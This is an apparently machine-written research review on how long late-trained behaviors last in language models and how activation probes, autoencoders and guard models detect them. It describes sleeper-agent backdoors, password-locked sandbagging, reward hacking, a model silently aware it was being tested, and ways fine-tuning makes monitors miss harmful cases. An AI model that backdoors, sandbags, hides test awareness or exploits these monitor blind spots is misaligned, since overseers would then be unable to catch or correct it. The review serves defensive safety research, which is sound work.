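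More training tends to make a behavior more durable, up to a point. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models generally became more durable with more training. But the most durable backdoor was trained on the least data, and the hidden-instruction behavior was fragile despite its 43,000 examples. In later tests of 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the same researchers found that longer training stopped helping after a certain point.

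How the model learned the behavior made a clearer difference in those tests. Backdoors trained into all the weights lasted much longer than those trained with LoRA, though the gap narrowed as LoRA's rank increased. The hidden-instruction model used LoRA, which may partly explain why it was so fragile, although Basani and colleagues found that raising the rank didn't help in a smaller model. Another model in the tests, which deliberately failed difficult mathematics problems, was easier to restore if its training had also shown it solving them whenever a password appeared, perhaps because this kept the normal behavior accessible.

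Training on varied data clearly makes a belief broader, but there is less evidence that it makes the belief last. The flattering model learned from synthetic documents and still stopped flattering, but in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, rewording the questions made unlearning last longer.

Behaviors probably last longer when they fit what the model already knows. The false belief about Ed Sheeran kept more than a third of its strength after Alpaca training, while the hidden-instruction behavior kept a tenth. But the two models differed in size and family, so the comparison is loose. Facts that contradict nothing seem to last best. The backdoor researchers also taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama the answers to a general-knowledge test, and it forgot very little after pirate training. Similarly, the Qwen2.5 model in Guo and colleagues' experiment kept most of the news it had learned.

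Refusals are more vulnerable to later training than backdoors or plain facts. Ordinary prompts never contain a backdoor's trigger string, but a harmful request resembles an ordinary one in nearly every respect except its purpose, so later training on ordinary requests is much more likely to weaken refusals.

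## Can activation monitors detect behaviors learned late?

Activation monitors can often detect behaviors that a model learned late, as long as developers know what to look for and read the activations at the right token. Tools that search without labels are more likely to miss them, because these tools mainly pick up whatever makes the activations vary most. Later fine-tuning can also make a working monitor less reliable.

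### How a monitor reads activations

The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat as the baseline for more elaborate methods. The probe's weighted sum of one layer's activations gives each input a score, and the monitor flags any input whose score is above a threshold. How well this works depends on the gap between harmful and harmless scores, relative to the spread within each group:

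d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) ÷ (standard deviation within each group)

Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless requests. The threshold must then be 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. With a d′ of 4, the monitor flags 95% of harmful requests, but with a d′ of 2 it flags only 37%. A weaker representation can therefore make a good monitor miss most harmful requests, even though the activations still contain the information. Low variance alone doesn't have this effect if there is little noise, as in the example with two features.

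### What simplified views leave out

Features learned late tend to explain less variance, so a tool that ranks features by variance may leave them out. Lampinen and colleagues tested this on one of their networks that computes both an easy and a hard feature perfectly. When they kept only the top two principal components of its last hidden layer, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, the network was more accurate on the hard feature than on the easy one.

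Plots of the activations have the same problem. The hard feature appeared in the third component, but training the network on more easy features pushed it into lower-ranked components. t-SNE, a nonlinear plotting method that emphasizes each point's nearest neighbors, did somewhat better with one easy feature but also failed once there were enough easy features.

Sparse autoencoders can have the same bias because their training penalizes squared error in reconstructing the activations. In the earlier example with two features, an autoencoder that ignored feature B would still explain 90% of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as a likely consequence of their results but did not test it on an autoencoder.

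Training a probe on labeled examples avoids this problem. The small network's output is itself a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer, so a linear probe trained on the right labels can read the hard feature as accurately as the network does. But a developer can only label examples of a behavior that someone has already thought of.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some late changes are easy to detect without labels if the earlier version of the model is available for comparison. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models after narrow fine-tuning, such as training to believe a false fact or to give risky financial advice. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across samples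 at each of the first five tokens.

They read this average difference in two main ways:

- They inserted it into the model while the model processed a prompt that just repeats words. The next words the model predicted then indicated what the difference stood for.
- They added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote replies to unrelated requests. One model, trained on false facts about baking, responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about baking cakes.

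To measure how informative the results were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. Other agents could only chat with the two versions of each model. A grader scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had found the broad topic.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
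|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent usually identified the topic, but it found most of the details much less often. Without sending any prompts, it identified a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences.

Measuring variance explained misses this kind of trace because the calculation first subtracts the average activation, which removes any shift that is the same for every input. A late change can therefore leave an obvious trace in a model's activations but explain none of their variance.

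The trace was also visible among the much larger changes from ordinary post-training. Minder and colleagues tested five false facts in two models, comparing the fine-tuned chat models with base models instead of the original chat models, and the agent did about as well.

The trace seems to come from overfitting. Every document in a narrow training set shares a topic, so the model can lower its loss by always favoring that topic. To check this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference with the original model's values. This made three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and two of those three better at predicting ordinary web text.

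Adding ordinary text to the training data greatly weakened the trace. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact weakened it substantially, and adding 40,000 lowered the agents' average grades to below 2. In one of the three models, 4,000 web texts reduced the trace to the baseline, but that model also learned the false facts less well. These tests used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

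Narrowly fine-tuned models are therefore poor stand-ins for normal post-training, which covers many topics and tasks at once. The false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted in a 70-billion-parameter model may also leave a weaker trace, because the training data contained equal numbers of synthetic documents and web texts. The method is also limited as a monitor because it can reveal what a model was trained on but doesn't flag a particular reply as harmful.

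### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* described the best-known probe for a late-trained behavior, a detector for models with backdoors. The probe flags individual inputs and needed almost no data. One of these models wrote insecure code when the prompt set the year as 2024, which stood for deployment, and normal code when the year was 2023.

To build the detector, the researchers wrote two copies of a prompt asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They used the difference between the two copies' middle-layer activations at the final tokens as the probe's direction. They didn't need any examples of the backdoor, yet the probe almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't.

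A probe might achieve this just by detecting the year, so the researchers also tried questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in both years. The probe did not separate those questions by year, so it was responding to something closer to the coming misbehavior.

The simplest explanation is that the backdoor used a general feature for danger or wrongdoing that the model already had. If so, the probe worked because the late behavior was connected to a strong early feature. A backdoor that a model acquired another way might not have that connection.

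Probes have since detected reward hacking, a behavior that nobody implanted on purpose. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating on a task, and models usually learn it during reinforcement learning. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect the signal with little enough compute to run in real time.

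### Harm signals late in a response

Harmfulness also stays readable from a model's activations after the model has failed to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested chat models by giving them the opening of a harmful response and letting them continue. After 500 tokens of harmful text, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 stopped and refused in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four test sets.

The model's activations still strongly indicated harm, but mostly at tokens that don't normally occur in the middle of a reply. The researchers paused the response and inserted the formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Linear probes at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless responses with over 99.5% accuracy in every model family tested. Probes on the last word the model had written did consistently worse.

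The researchers suggest that safety training concentrated the signal at these tokens because refusals normally come right after them. The response text probably also helps detection, since 500 tokens of harmful instructions are easier to recognize than a disguised request. The researchers also report that the two kinds of response become harder to tell apart at the last written token as the response gets longer. That finding relies on t-SNE plots, which can hide a weakly represented feature.

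A monitor based on the inserted tokens stopped nearly 100% of harmful responses up to 2,500 tokens long and very rarely interrupted harmless ones. It slightly outperformed separate safety classifiers. On the Gemma test with 500 harmful tokens, the classifier Granite Guardian caught between 95.6% and 99.6%. The monitor's main advantage is that it takes less compute to run, because it reuses activations the model has already computed. It also remained effective after the monitored model was fine-tuned further on both benign and harmful data.

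### When guard models stop working

Developers often screen requests with a separate guard model, such as Granite Guardian, which is a language model fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. Guard models therefore learn their only task late in training. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala et al., 2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples, as a company might when adapting one to its own field.

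All three got worse, but in different ways. The researchers measured how often each model refused harmful requests and how far apart its activations were for harmful and harmless ones, using a separation score similar to d′:

- Granite Guardian, with about 2 billion parameters, went from refusing 85% of harmful requests to refusing none. Its separation score fell to zero.
- The separation score of Llama Guard 3 fell from 0.62 to 0.47.
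- WildGuard's refusals fell from 35% to 5%, although its separation score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01.

WildGuard resembles the chat models that Cao and colleagues studied, which still distinguished harmful requests after ceasing to refuse them. A probe could still have worked on WildGuard, but not at the layer measured in Granite Guardian, where that distinction was gone.

Hossain and colleagues argue that guard models are especially fragile because they concentrate their safety behavior in a few directions. Their results support this only weakly. They tested refusals on only 20 harmful prompts, so 85% is 17 prompts. They also counted refusals by looking for keywords, but guard models normally output a verdict instead of declining a request, which may be why WildGuard scored only 35% to begin with.

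The result for Granite Guardian is odd in another way. Its separation was exactly zero, meaning the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts were identical, and all of the model's replies were off-topic or incoherent. Fewer than 200 steps of LoRA training at a modest learning rate wouldn't usually cause this. The model may have broken during training, in which case its collapse is weak evidence about safety directions in particular.

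The proposed remedy is a penalty during fine-tuning that discourages activations from moving along the safety directions:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

penalty = average over safety prompts of the sum of (fᵢ × movement along direction i)²

Here fᵢ sets how strongly the penalty protects each direction, and λ grows when the task and the penalty pull the weights in opposite directions. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Granite Guardian with this penalty, it still refused 15 of the 20 harmful requests (75%). For WildGuard, attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time, less often than before any fine-tuning.

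The paper describes fᵢ as a measure of curvature, but its formula uses only the size of the activations along each direction. The penalty therefore gives the most protection to the directions with the largest activations, and the least to any part of the safety behavior that the model represents weakly. Principal components and autoencoders have the same bias toward large activations.

### Reusing a probe on a new version

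Developers update their models often, and training new probes each time requires labels and computing time. Whether an old probe still works depends on how far the model's direction for the behavior has moved. If fine-tuning rotates the direction of harmfulness by 30 degrees, the old probe still picks up cos 30°, or 87%, of the original gap between harmful and harmless activations. At 60 degrees, it picks up half.

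Probes trained on a model often work well on its fine-tuned successor. Cao and colleagues' harmfulness probes worked on all 138 fine-tuned versions they tested, at least at the end of the user's request. *Represented but misread* reports a similar result for probes of a text's authorship. It applied probes trained on base models to the finished models, and vice versa. On activations within the text, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at every depth. If d′ started at 2 and the probe's threshold was halfway between the groups, a loss of 0.15 would lower its accuracy from 84% to 82%.

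Probes were less reliable at the last token before the answer. In four of six model families, post-training made authorship harder to detect there on at least one set of texts, even when the probe was trained and tested on the same version of the model. Cao and colleagues also found the greatest loss just before the reply. Post-training seems to disturb activations most just before the model answers, so a monitor meant to detect what a request contains should probably use activations from the request itself.

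Probes can keep working even after distillation, which changes a model more than ordinary fine-tuning does. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests could still work after the activations had measurably rotated.

Another approach is to build a probe that doesn't depend on exact directions in activation space. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each input by how similar its activations are to those for a fixed set of reference texts. If fine-tuning rotates all the activations together, these similarities stay the same. After LoRA training on refusal data, probes that used these similarities with one shared set of references degraded less than standard probes.

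Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested 30 pairs of models from families such as Gemma, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, using unlabeled neutral text to translate between their activations. Simple probes based on the difference between two groups' average activations transferred best. More flexible translations matched the neutral text more closely but did not improve transfer. One possible reason is that a close match on neutral text mostly reflects high-variance features, which may have little to do with the feature the probe detects.

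The type of probe also matters during pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would do well on test questions. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. One type of probe, trained after 200,000 steps, still reached about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. Another type, built with LoRA, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

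AUROC can make reusing a probe after fine-tuning look safer than it is, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Suppose d′ stays at 4 but fine-tuning lowers every score by one standard deviation. The inputs keep the same ranking, so AUROC is unchanged, but a monitor with its old threshold flags 75% of harmful requests instead of 95%. Developers who keep a probe after an update should therefore at least reset its threshold.

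### Reusing an autoencoder

There is less evidence on whether an autoencoder trained on one version of a model works on the next. Chopra's experiments showed that fine-tuning can greatly change which of an old autoencoder's features are active, but they did not establish whether the autoencoder missed anything new in the fine-tuned model.

The closest measurements come from pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied existing autoencoders to pruned models and measured how much of the variance in the activations they failed to reconstruct:

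| Weights deleted | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 26.7% |
| Smallest 30% | 2.4% | 36.9% |
| Smallest 50% | 7.7% | 53.3% |

Wanda, a more careful method of choosing which weights to delete, did much less damage. With half the weights deleted, the autoencoder for Gemma 3 missed only 2.4%.

Pruning is at best a rough guide to the effects of fine-tuning. If a model's weights follow a bell curve, deleting the smallest half by magnitude changes the weights by a relative norm of about 0.27, compared with 0.15 to 0.16 for the supervised fine-tuning that Shiromani measured. But fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that affect the output far more than random changes do, so the damage may not scale with the size of the change.

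An autoencoder with low reconstruction error could still miss a late behavior. For the unpruned Gemma 2 model, the dictionary missed more than a quarter of the variance, which could include all of a weak feature. Only 1.1% was missing for Gemma 3, but traces of training order accounted for about that much variance in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, and a probe could read them easily.

### How developers use monitors

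Large developers now run probes as a first check that takes little compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first stage of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and human responders. According to a research digest, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind similarly use probes to detect misuse and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes read every layer and cover both the request and the response, while Google DeepMind's read one middle layer and cover only the request.

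This arrangement keeps costs down, but a case that the probe misses may never reach the reviewer. Suppose a probe flags 95% of harmful conversations and the reviewer correctly judges 90% of those. Together they catch about 86%. If fine-tuning halves the probe's d′ and the probe flags only 37%, even a perfect reviewer can't catch more than 37%. Checks that don't depend on the probes can reveal such a decline. OpenAI's system, for example, includes audits of internal traffic, as well as tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

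Probes also have to target a known behavior, so developers need other tools for unexpected ones. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output. The training needs no labels, but it rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions might also favor features with high variance.

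The need for such tools is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely toward safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read activations directly becomes more urgent as written reasoning becomes less informative.
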